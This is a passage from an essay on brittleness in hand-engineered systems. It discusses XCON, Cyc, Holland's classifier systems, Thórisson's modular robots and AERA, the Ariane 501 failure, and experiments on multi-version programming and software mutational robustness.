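McDermott's team had already rewritten XCON once, in 1980, when a new version of its rule language became available. The rewrite took four person-months and reduced 750 rules to 500, although the new program could do more. The team eliminated about 150 of the old rules by removing duplication, replacing groups of specific rules with general ones, and simplifying the program's strategies. McDermott concluded that developers had to build such programs piece by piece, because experts revealed their knowledge that way, but that the result was likely to be convoluted and hard to follow. He expected XCON to need more than one rewrite.

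Digital also had to find people who could maintain XCON. Polit, one of the company's AI engineers, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who took over XCON had no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. The company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

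In 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) call the upkeep a "nightmare" in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* and blame it partly on rules whose purpose was unclear. A maintainer could read what a rule did and still not know why it was there, or whether its author had added a condition because the hardware required it or only to make the rule fire before another.

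Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. RIME required programmers to state what job a rule did, such as proposing a next step, choosing between proposals or carrying one out. The order in which XCON worked then depended less on how the interpreter ranked the rules. People still had to write every rule, so RIME addressed the effort and risk of each change without reducing the amount of knowledge they had to supply.

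Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential for easier maintenance while Digital was still writing it. They could examine whether the new structure made rules easier to find and understand, but not whether the rules would stay that way after several years in which half of them changed annually, the problem that had led to the rewrite.

The rate of change is also a poor measure of brittleness, because much of it came from Digital's products. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, describes PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment for the American company AT&T, and reports that some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. PROSE's developers wrote most of its knowledge as constraints instead of steps. In one type of shelf, for example, two kinds of circuit board share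 seven slots, so the number of one kind cannot exceed seven minus the number of the other. This constraint holds whatever the program considers first, and the software could detect many contradictions between definitions before anyone used them. Wright and colleagues say that these checks made the knowledge much easier to maintain. They are judging their own product, but PROSE does suggest that some of XCON's fragility came from the way it combined rules, not from hand-writing as such.

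### Cyc: writing down common sense

More configuration rules would not have helped XCON with questions about anything other than configuration. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that large programs had always had two major limitations, their brittleness on problems their builders had not foreseen and the amount of labour needed to build them. They considered machine learning, automatic programming and programs that understand natural language attractive remedies, but decades of work had convinced them that all three failed to scale up because they lacked a substantial base of knowledge about the real world. They proposed building that base first.

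Douglas Lenat had started the project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and it became a company, Cycorp, ten years later. Its staff wrote assertions in a formal language based on logic. Most were facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Many held only by default, and a more specific assertion could override them. Others held only in a certain context, which Cyc's developers called a microtheory. For example, Dracula is a vampire in the context of Bram Stoker's novel, but there are no vampires in the context of the real world. The two assertions do not contradict each other because they belong to different microtheories. To answer a question, Cyc selected relevant contexts and looked for chains of assertions that led to an answer. It used many specialised reasoning procedures because a general search through all the assertions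 would have been far too slow.

When a program's specialist rules ran out, it was meant to fall back on the store's more general knowledge, or on an analogy with another subject, as people do. For MYCIN's cholera patient, the specialist rules might contain only the facts that cholera causes severe diarrhoea and that tetracycline takes days to work. General assertions could supply the rest: severe diarrhoea drains the body of fluid, a person who loses too much fluid soon dies, and a treatment cannot help someone who dies before it takes effect. From these, a program could infer that the antibiotic alone was not enough, even if nobody had written a rule about fluids in cholera. If Cyc worked as intended, performance would decline gradually outside the specialist field instead of failing completely.

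The fallback had similar limits. If nobody had entered the assertion about fluid loss, the chain would break there, and the program could not distinguish a missing fact from a false one. Lenat bet that such gaps would become rare once the store was large enough, and that Cyc could then learn much of the rest by reading.

### Four decades of results

Cyc did find uses. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, worked with Cycorp on a system that turned medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models produce plausible text that is often wrong and hard to audit, whereas Cyc can show each step from its assertions to its conclusion. They proposed using a system like Cyc to check a language model's output.

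The main criticism of Cyc is that the general ability never appeared. In a long history of the project published in 2025, Yuxi Liu estimated that some 30 million assertions had taken about 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had become generally intelligent or begun to learn by itself at the rate Lenat had predicted, and also criticised Cycorp's secrecy. Cyc's applications in selected fields do not show whether it had general ability, because specialists prepared it for each of them. The relevant test would compare two versions of a program, one with the general store and one without it, and measure how steeply their performance fell on questions from fields nobody had prepared. Without such results, Cyc's defenders can show that the store was useful, but not that it cured brittleness.

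### Holland's alternative: rules that compete and change

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had interpreted the same failures differently. In his 1986 essay *Escaping Brittleness*, he argued that expert systems were brittle because people had to step in whenever the subject shifted slightly, and that a program would have to learn from experience to avoid this. His classifier systems also consist of if-then rules, but each rule has a strength that changes with its results. Rules that match the current situation compete by making bids in proportion to their strength, and a winner gives the amount of its bid to the rules that created the situation it matched. If a rule of strength 100 bids 10 and its action then receives a reward of 30, it ends with a strength of 120, and the earlier rule gains 10 without having received any reward directly. Over many trials,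 credit passes back along a chain of rules. The system also creates new rules by exchanging parts of the conditions of strong ones. For example, cutting the conditions 11#0 and 0#11 in the middle, where # stands for "either value", and swapping their second halves gives 1111 and 0##0. The new rules replace weak ones and survive only if they prove useful.

A system of this kind could in principle have repaired the invented XCON example, since a rule that made the program leave out controllers would have lost strength. But the system would first have had to produce bad configurations, and somebody would have had to score them. In classifier systems, credit also travelled slowly and unreliably along long chains of rules, and general rules that did well in easy situations could displace the specific rules needed in hard ones. In the 1990s, researchers got better results by judging rules on how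 accurately they predicted rewards instead of on the size of the rewards.

Later history supports Holland on the need for learning, though the learning that succeeded most widely took place in neural networks rather than populations of rules. Language models now answer everyday questions on subjects for which nobody wrote a rule, including whether a cholera patient needs fluids. Their success also supports part of Lenat's diagnosis, because they differ from MYCIN largely in the breadth of what they have absorbed. But it counts against his view that people would first have to enter a large store of common sense by hand. The models still depended on a vast base of human knowledge, since they learned from text that people wrote, but people wrote that text for one another, and no team had to translate it into logic. Lenat and Marcus's case for explicit checking is strongest where learned systems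 fail to detect their own limits, as AlphaGo did in the game it lost.

Acting on either diagnosis would still have left Digital with some of its work. Wright and colleagues note that some of the constraints in AT&T's configurator came from marketing decisions or manufacturing costs, so nobody could have derived them from the structure of the equipment. Past orders would not have reflected such a decision on the day the company made it, so even with a program that learned from those orders, someone would still have had to enter the decision.

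## Modular robots assembled by hand: Thórisson's case against manual design

Unlike XCON, a single program that did one job, a robot that plays a board game with a child has to see, listen, talk, plan and move. Its builders usually write or borrow a separate program for each task. Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University, built such systems for years before concluding that this method could not lead to general intelligence. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) called the method constructionist AI because the developer acts like a construction worker. He wanted to replace it with constructivist AI, in which a system writes much of its own code and reorganises itself as it learns.

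Thórisson's two main examples came from his own research. The Cognitive Map architecture gave Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO various skills, including playing board games with children. Its modules handled perception, decisions, memory and movement, and each was a hand-written program of between a few dozen and tens of thousands of lines. The other was an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. He thought it might be the first system to learn politeness in conversation. People had specified all the host's modules, but some of those modules learned, so it was only partly hand-engineered. Thórisson admitted that critics might find two systems too few to generalise from.

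### Modules and message boards

The modules in both systems communicated through message boards, which Thórisson calls whiteboards. A module posts a message of a certain type, and every module subscribed to that type receives it. The sender doesn't have to specify the recipients, so developers can add a module without rewriting the rest.

Thórisson, Benko and colleagues (2004), in *Constructionist Design Methodology for Interactive Intelligences*, had described this way of building and tried it on Mirage, a ghostly figure that appeared to stand in a real room when the user wore special glasses. When the user points at a lamp and asks what it is, the speech recogniser posts the words, and one perception module works out which objects the user was pointing at while speaking. A second matches the words to the objects by their time stamps. A decision module then chooses a reply, and a scheduler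 makes the figure speak and gesture.

This works only if all the modules agree on what the messages contain. Mirage greeted anyone who came within one metre. Suppose the team had replaced the tracking module with one that reported distances in centimetres. The system would have treated a visitor 80 centimetres away as 80 metres away and ignored them, even though each module worked as its author intended.

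Thórisson argued that dependence on particular data formats kept developers from using the message boards' flexibility. Third-party software, such as speech recognisers, made this worse because developers often could not change it. He also found that loosely connected modules interacted in rare and complicated ways, as XCON's maintainers had found with their rules.

### Whether every module was essential

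According to Thórisson, every piece of the two systems was essential: "take any one away and they break". His group had built systems with more than 80 modules. By his description, each module was a single point of failure whose loss would stop the whole system. If performance instead fell in proportion to the number of modules lost, losing one of 80 would reduce it by 1.25 per cent.

Thórisson reported no experiment that tested this claim by removing modules, and "break" could mean either that the robot stops or that it loses a skill. He also explained that the systems switched modules on and off as circumstances changed, so losing an idle module might not matter until the system needed it.

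The design of Mirage suggests that some parts mattered much more than others. Without the program that summarised the news, it could not have read out headlines, but it should still have been able to identify a lamp. It greeted people if they came close or said its name, so it could probably have greeted them even without its speech recogniser. This is a small case of degeneracy in a hand-engineered system. Losing the decision module, however, would have stopped it from responding at all. In the demonstration, the speech synthesiser was so unclear that people understood little beyond the shortest remarks, yet the rest of the system went on working.

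The design method encouraged single points of failure. Thórisson and his co-authors advised developers to avoid duplicating information and, where possible, to put only one module in charge of each set of data. This keeps copies from contradicting each other, but if that module stops, no other module can supply its data.

### The reliability of 80 modules

If all the modules in a system must work, and they fail independently of one another, the reliability of the whole is

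*R* = *p*ⁿ

where *n* is the number of modules and *p* is the share of the time each one works. With 80 modules that each work 99 per cent of the time, *R* is 0.99 to the power 80, or about 45 per cent. To bring the whole system up to 99 per cent, each module would have to work about 99.987 per cent of the time, which means failing roughly once in 8,000 occasions instead of once in 100.

These figures are illustrative and do not describe ASIMO or the radio host. They change a good deal if the designers make some modules optional, so that the system can still do something useful without them.

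| Design, with each module working 99% of the time | Essential functions available | All functions available |
|---|---|---|
| 8 modules, all essential | 92% | 92% |
| 80 modules, all essential | 45% | 45% |
| 80 modules, 20 essential | 82% | 45% |
| The same, with a spare for each essential module | 99.8% | 55% |

In the third design, all 80 modules work together no more often than in the second. But the robot runs 82 per cent of the time instead of 45, because for the extra 37 per cent it carries on with at least one module not working, when the second design would have stopped. The designers have to write a decision module that can act without some of its usual messages, but they do not have to make any module more reliable.

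These figures also depend on the assumption that modules fail independently. If all 80 modules always failed at the same moments, for example because they shared a faulty power supply, the second design would work 99 per cent of the time. If no two ever failed at the same moment, it would work only 20 per cent of the time. Spares give no protection against common-cause failures, so a design that relies on them works less often when failures coincide.

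### The argument from untestable states

The calculation treats failures as random, but a programming mistake produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Thórisson based a more general argument on such mistakes in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*. Together with the conclusion of his earlier paper, it runs as follows:

1. Large systems that people design and write by hand contain mistakes.
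2. Each mistake shows only when the system is in a particular state and its environment is in a particular state.
3. There are far too many such pairs of states to test.
4. A system that cannot analyse how it achieves its goals cannot look for ways to improve itself.
5. General intelligence therefore requires systems that largely construct themselves.

The first premise is hard to dispute for any large program, and it also applies to the part of a self-constructing system that people have to write. It does not establish how many of the mistakes do serious harm, which experimenters have measured by putting errors into working code.

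The second premise is true of many mistakes, though others show up the first time the program runs. For example, a module in the radio host might divide by the length of the pause between two speakers. The fault could stay hidden for months, until a guest starts talking at the exact instant the host finishes and the pause is zero.

For the third premise, suppose each of 80 modules has only two possible states and the environment has 1,000. That gives 2⁸⁰ × 1,000, or about 10²⁷, pairs of system and environment states. Testing a million pairs a second would take some 38 trillion years. Thórisson is right that nobody can test them all, though he also remarks that engineers do this for aircraft. Engineers can't literally do that, for the same reason, so the reliability of aircraft must come from something other than exhaustive testing.

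Developers can learn about a system without trying every pair. If each module responds only to its own state and the states of three others, they have 16 combinations to test per module, or 1,280 for all 80 modules, at each setting of the environment. This is one of the main reasons for dividing software into modules, although it fails where modules interact unexpectedly. Developers can also test situations drawn at random from normal use. If 3,000 of these produce no failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in such use is below one in 1,000. Muehlhauser also brought up formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a proof that can cover all states at once.

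These methods reveal little about situations that nobody thought to sample or specify. A proof that MYCIN always prescribed a drug active against the organism would not have shown that the cholera patient needed fluids. The third premise is therefore better support for the scope claim than for the idea that hand-written systems must be unreliable at their intended work.

Thórisson's fourth premise, that improvement requires self-analysis, is too strong. Holland's classifier systems could improve without analysing how their rules worked. Repair can require even less understanding. A supervising program can restart a module that has stopped posting messages, even if it has no information about what the module does. Self-analysis might make improvement faster or more reliable, but that is a weaker claim and would need evidence.

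Designers can also add some self-monitoring by hand. When Mirage's decision module received contradictory inputs or could not choose a response, it could make the figure apologise and ask the user to repeat the request. Message boards make further monitoring fairly easy to add, because much of the traffic passes through one place. A supervisor could detect that the speech recogniser had stopped sending messages, restart it, and switch the decision module to relying on gestures in the meantime. Most of the fragility that Thórisson reported under damage seems to come from a lack of such fallbacks, which his group could have written.

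Thórisson replies that people design the safeguards too, so the safeguards are limited by what those people can foresee. This objection is reasonable, since the supervisor would catch a recogniser that had stopped, but not one that kept posting plausible, wrong words, unless its designers had also thought of that. Hand-written monitoring makes degradation more graceful for the kinds of trouble its designers anticipated. Thórisson's case for learning and self-inspection is strongest in situations nobody anticipated, where the system still has to work out for itself what has gone wrong.

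The conclusion depends on two further assumptions. The first is that general intelligence is too complex to build by hand, which Thórisson (2009) called a hypothesis, and the second is that self-constructed code will be less brittle than hand-written code. The argument identifies a real weakness of manual design but does not show that self-construction would fix it. A system that rewrites itself also has untested states. Its changes could introduce mistakes as well as correct them, and each change can invalidate earlier tests.

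### Are neural networks built by hand?

Thórisson told Muehlhauser that every existing approach to AI was constructionist, including "sub-symbolic" ones, a category that includes neural networks. Part of his reasoning is that, although neural networks learn their behaviour, designers still have to choose the system's task, define its inputs and outputs, and train it for each new task.

The classification makes some sense as an account of autonomy, since people chose the task for a network that recognises faces. But it is less useful for explaining brittleness, because it puts MYCIN's 500 rules in the same class as a network with millions of connection strengths that nobody wrote. His first premise concerns mistakes in hand-written code. A network's training program may contain such mistakes, but when the network misclassifies a photograph, the cause is usually what it learned.

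Learned systems can be brittle too, as in an experiment by Thórisson's own group. In *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format*, Eberding, Thórisson and colleagues (2021) trained five learning programs to balance a pole on a simulated cart by pushing it left or right. Once a program could keep the pole up for an average of 195 time steps (3.9 seconds) over 100 attempts, the researchers swapped the controls, so that "left" pushed the cart right, and later swapped them back.

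Performance collapsed in all five programs when the controls changed. The two based on Q-learning adapted faster after each switch, but two other programs that learned from rewards needed long retraining. In further tests of one of these slower programs, the longer it had practised with reversed controls, the worse it did when the normal ones returned. Only OpenNARS for Applications, a program that learns by reasoning from experience, returned to roughly its original performance in the last phase, which suggests it had kept what it first learned.

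The researchers also gave the programs an extra input that showed whether the controls were reversed. This helped three of them, but the other two then failed to reach the target at all, possibly because nobody had retuned their settings. The extra input should have made the task easier, but it also changed the conditions people had set the programs up for.

These results fit Thórisson's low opinion of current methods. They also weaken the link between brittleness and hand-written code, because nobody wrote the policies that failed. Contrary to his fourth premise, the Q-learning programs got better at adapting even though they had no model of their own workings.

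Language models also pose a problem for his classification because they handle such a wide range of subjects. If they are constructionist, that approach has produced much broader systems than he expected in 2009, when he predicted that existing methods would stall. If they are not, there is a third option besides writing a system's knowledge by hand and having the system construct its own architecture. His separate objection to neural networks does not depend on how they are classified. In Computer Weekly's *Icelandic researcher advocates for an overhaul of artificial intelligence*, he argues that they cannot reliably distinguish causes from coincidences, and so cannot flag for users when their output is made up. This is close to McCarthy's complaint about programs that do not recognise their limits, and experiments can test it.

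### AERA: a system that writes its own code

Thórisson's 2009 proposal listed what a system would need but, as the blog Conscious Entities (2010) remarked, didn't explain in detail how to build one. He wanted systems that keep track of real time, monitor themselves through feedback, and consist of very small components that they can inspect and recombine. He cited one precursor, Loki, which had hundreds of thousands of such components and took part in theatre performances in Paris in 2005.

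If a system needed all of its 200,000 components to work, and each worked 99.999 per cent of the time, the whole system would work only about 14 per cent of the time. Constructivist systems therefore need to tolerate the loss of components even more than ASIMO did, but writing their own code does not guarantee that they can.

His group then built AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. AERA represents what it learns as small models of cause and effect, which it can inspect and extend while it runs. In its best-known demonstration, it learned to conduct a television-style interview by watching people do one. According to Computer Weekly, which repeats the researchers' account, AERA started with two pages of code and observed for 20 hours on an ordinary desktop computer. It wrote more than 100 pages of code and could then play either interviewer or interviewee, speaking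 grammatically and taking turns at the right moments.

The demonstration is good evidence that a system can learn a complicated skill that nobody programmed step by step. The radio host had learned when to speak, but AERA also learned what to say and do. People still contributed more than the two pages. They also designed the architecture, its programming language and its top-level goals. The project's website, OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, states that no system can build itself completely from scratch. AERA differs from ASIMO's software in how much people specified, but it still has a hand-engineered core.

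AERA was also tested on the same activity it had observed, an interview. Researchers could measure how steeply its performance falls in unfamiliar conditions by adding a second guest, or by having the guest answer every question with another question. They would need to give a hand-written interviewer the same test to tell whether self-construction made a difference.

Eberding and colleagues explain how AERA is supposed to handle unfamiliar conditions. Each correct prediction raises a causal model's success rate, and AERA classes the model as strong once that rate passes a threshold. Suppose it has a strong model that pushing "left" moves the cart left, and then somebody reverses the controls. When strong models suddenly fail, AERA treats this as a change in context rather than an error in the models. It stores them separately, learns new ones, and brings back the old ones if the original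 conditions return. It should therefore avoid the relearning that slowed other programs. But AERA was not among the five programs in the experiment. The researchers described a similar test of AERA, on a changing task, as the next phase of their work.

Later work did test AERA in unfamiliar situations. Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024) gave it a way to form new causal models by analogy. AERA looks for similarities between new and familiar situations that matter to its current goal, forms hypotheses about cause and effect, and tests them by acting. They evaluated this on a task that involved learning motor skills. Arash Sheikhlar's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous causal generalization* (2024), deals with the same problem. Any results from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find. The motor task is also far from the open-ended novelty that Thórisson's argument is about.

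The theory behind AERA also implies a limit on what the system can learn. In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, Thórisson (2020) requires a new phenomenon to share at least one observable or inferred feature with what the system already knows. The initial code, or seed, must itself refer to things the system can observe. Such a system may extend its scope a long way, but it starts from a point that people chose. If they leave out a sensor or a type of measurement, the system may be unable to learn about things that only the missing input would have detected.

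OpenAERA's *Publications*, the project's list of papers up to 2023, covers learning, attention, explanation and evaluation, but no title refers to damage or the loss of components. A suitable experiment would delete a growing share of AERA's learned models during an interview and record how much performance drops and how much AERA relearns. It should also delete parts of the seed. AERA might replace a lost model by observing more interviews, but it needs the seed to learn, so this two-page, human-written seed could be its single point of failure.

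## Single coding errors and backup copies: Ariane 501 and experiments on software faults

The guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket was not AI, but it is relevant here because official investigators traced every step by which one hand-written assumption destroyed a whole system. Nobody has done this for MYCIN, XCON or Thórisson's robots. The rocket also carried a spare copy of the unit that failed, which is the usual remedy for a single point of failure, but the spare failed before the main unit did.

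### The flight of 4 June 1996

On its first flight, Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds after the flight sequence started, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs the failure from flight data, the software and the memory of the two guidance units, which searchers recovered near the launch site.

Each guidance unit, or inertial reference system, used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure how the rocket was moving and which way it pointed. The active unit sent these measurements to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. The second unit had the same hardware and software and ran in parallel, so the main computer could switch to it immediately.

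The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. This calculation is valid only while the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

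The failure then went as follows:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The alignment code calculated a number related to this velocity, which rose far above its usual range.
2. The code converted the number from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation.
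3. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing a record of it and shutting down its processor. The spare unit did this first.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
5. The active unit's last output included diagnostic data. The main computer treated these as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
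6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces separated the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error, found seven variables that could cause it, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, and because they thought these variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal velocity variable on Ariane 4. There is no evidence that anyone checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

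This makes the error hard to assign to just one of the three claims about hand-engineered systems. The unprotected conversion was a small coding mistake, but it did no harm within the range its programmers had in mind. It became dangerous when other people reused the code outside that range, as the scope claim would predict. No component had worn out or broken, and the Inquiry Board remarks that the shutdown switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

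### The decision to shut down

The shutdown, rather than the exception itself, destroyed the rocket, because a unit that restarts in flight cannot easily work out which way it is pointing. According to the Inquiry Board, the engineers had designed their error handling for random hardware failures. It makes sense to stop a processor with a hardware fault and use the other one, since the faulty processor's output may be wrong, but the same response to a programming error stops both.

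The program could instead have replaced any number above 32,767 with 32,767. That result would have been wrong, but it probably would not have affected the flight, because the alignment had no purpose by then. The program could also have abandoned the alignment and kept the rest of the unit running. The Board recommended switching off the alignment immediately after lift-off, confining exceptions to the task in which they occur, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data. The last recommendation is close to Marr's principle that poorer data should still yield part of the answer. Programmers could have written all of these safeguards by hand, and had already written a similar one for four of the seven variables.

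The engineers could also have found the error on the ground. They could not reproduce the rocket's acceleration on a test bench, but they could have fed the unit simulated signals based on the planned trajectory. An early plan for the full-system tests included something like this. In 1992 the project team decided to use a software model of the guidance units instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified and partly because the test signals would not have been precise enough. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. The missing test was therefore a specific one that engineers knew how to run, and it did not require searching the astronomical number of states in Thórisson's argument.

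### What a majority vote can and cannot fix

Spare copies work well against wear. Two identical pumps seldom fail at the same moment, because small differences in material and use make them wear out at different times. A shared design error can cause a common-cause failure, since the same input triggers it in every copy. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, attributes the success of redundant hardware to independent wear and notes that the case for redundancy does not carry over directly to software.

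In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann analysed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by running several copies and taking the majority's output. Suppose there are three units and each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The system fails if two or three units fail. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and all three fail with probability *p*³. The total is

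*P* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each unit fails 1 per cent of the time, *P* is about 0.0003, so the system fails about a thirtieth as often as one unit. If the units fail often enough, voting makes the system fail more often than a single unit. With *p* = 0.6, for example, *P* is about 0.65. The formula also assumes that whatever counts the votes never fails.

Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once. This shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and voting cannot correct the failures it produces. The system therefore fails at least 0.001 of the time, more than three times the figure for independent failures. Cases in which two units happen to fail separately bring the total to about 0.0012.

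| Share of failures common to all units | One unit | Three units | Five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 per cent | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 10 per cent | 0.01 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If failures are independent, going from three units to five makes the system about 30 times as reliable. If a tenth of failures are common to all units, the two extra units prevent less than a fifth of the remaining failures. Ariane 5 used a backup unit instead of voting among units, but the same limit applied. The last row of the table applies to the error that destroyed the rocket.

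### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If copies of a program share its mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job. This method, called multi-version or N-version programming, dates from the late 1970s. The versions run side by side, and a vote among their outputs determines the result. Advocates expected separate teams to make different mistakes, so the versions would rarely fail together.

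Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this expectation. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their answers with those of another program that had already been run on several million.

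Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of these. The paper's statistical test implies that if the programs had failed independently, with the same individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near zero, so rounding can make different angles look equal. Rounded to five decimal places, the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians are both 1. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a straight line. This omission caused 231 failures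 in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for this program. They concluded that multi-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Their later figures support this. On average, a single version failed on 0.0007 of the tests and a voting group of three failed on 0.00004, so voting prevented about 94 per cent of failures. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed on only about 0.000001 of the tests, so the real groups failed some 40 times as often as the theory predicted. In the simple model above, this result would require about 6 per cent of each version's failures to be common to all three.

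A second team writing its own guidance program probably would not have saved Ariane 5. Its program might have stored the number in a larger format or left out the alignment. But separate programming does not protect against mistakes in a shared specification, and both teams would have worked from one that omitted the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception.

### The replies

Advocates of the method strongly criticized the experiment. The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who co-wrote the standard vocabulary of faults and failures, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

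The critics argued that the students had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a stricter one would have removed most of the shared faults. In their own study of six versions of a flight-control program, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two programs can contain different mistakes and still fail on the same input, for example when that input is unusually difficult to handle. The value of voting depends on how often the programs fail together, which the critics had not reported. There was also no sign that the students' programs were worse than those in other studies. The six-version study also used a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms and variables, which left programmers less room to differ.

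Critics also objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. If two of three versions give different wrong answers, no wrong answer has a majority and the system can at least report a disagreement, so the critics thought such cases should not count as system failures. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. Which side is right depends on what the system can do after a disagreement. On the Swedish railways, two programs controlled the signals at Gothenburg, and if the programs disagreed, the lights turned red. In automotive terms this design is fail-safe, because different errors in the two programs lead to a red light. A rocket in flight has no comparable safe state.

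Eckhardt's study, whose researchers included one of the critics, provided the most useful evidence. It ran 20 versions from four universities on 921,000 tests. Single versions failed on 0.6% of the tests and groups of three on 0.02%, about 30 times less often, but failures were again not independent. All these experiments used students and small programs, so they cannot establish how often professionals' mistakes coincide in large systems. They do, however, put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes independent failures when calculating reliability.

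Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently at the reliability that life-critical systems require. For airliners, the American regulator's standard in practice means no more than one critical failure in a billion hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence, by testing alone, that software meets this standard, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years on one machine.

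### Random edits to working programs

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, one programmer typed the wrong index in a function call, so the program used the vertical coordinate of the wrong point. The program failed on only 1,297 of the million tests. It would have failed far more often if every small error broke software, a belief that researchers have since tested directly.

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random edits to 22 working programs, including the search tool grep and several web servers, and ran the program's tests after each edit. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped statements in the source code, or instructions in the compiled version. The researchers defined mutational robustness, a term borrowed from biology, as the share of edited programs that still compile and pass every test. They changed only code that the tests ran, since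 an edit anywhere else would have passed automatically. If several edits of the source produced the same compiled program, they counted only one.

On average, 36.8 per cent of the edited programs passed all their tests. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

| Type of program | Tests | Edits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Four sorting programs | 10 tests that cover all the code | 26.7% |
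| Four standard research programs | Thousands per program | 29.8% |
| Fourteen programs in practical use | Varied, often covering less than half the code | 43.7% |

Some edits may have passed because the tests missed the damage. The researchers took this possibility seriously, and it seems to explain part of the result, since the programs in practical use had the weakest tests and the highest scores in the table. For one image program, whose ten tests ran only 15 per cent of its statements, 90 per cent of the edits to the compiled code passed. In an extreme case, the researchers ran a sorting program without checking whether it had sorted anything, and 84.8 per cent of the edits passed.

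Weak tests do not explain all of it. The sorting programs were small enough to test thoroughly, and more than a quarter of the edits to them still did no detectable harm. Schulte and colleagues also inspected 35 successful edits to one of these programs by hand and found that the program still sorted correctly after each one. Twelve changed only the spaces in the output, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six added redundant computation. The remaining seven included three that affected a redundant condition and one in code that could never run. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) repeated the basic finding with a different tool and programming language.

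The measure is strict, because an edited program that fails one test out of 4,000 counts as broken even if it remains useful for almost everything. The experiment therefore does not show how gracefully the other 63 per cent failed. But the measure is also lenient, because each program contained only one edit. If a sorting program has a 27 per cent chance of surviving one random edit, and each further edit carries the same risk, its chance of surviving five is about 0.1 per cent. The researchers did produce working versions 250 edits away from the original, but they discarded every failure along the way.

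Random edits also differ from human mistakes. Programmers are unlikely to swap two arbitrary instructions, and much more likely to forget a case or rely on a false assumption, as the Ariane engineers did. The experiments show that not every small error breaks software, but they do not measure how often the errors people actually make break it. Even in these experiments, most random edits caused at least one test to fail.

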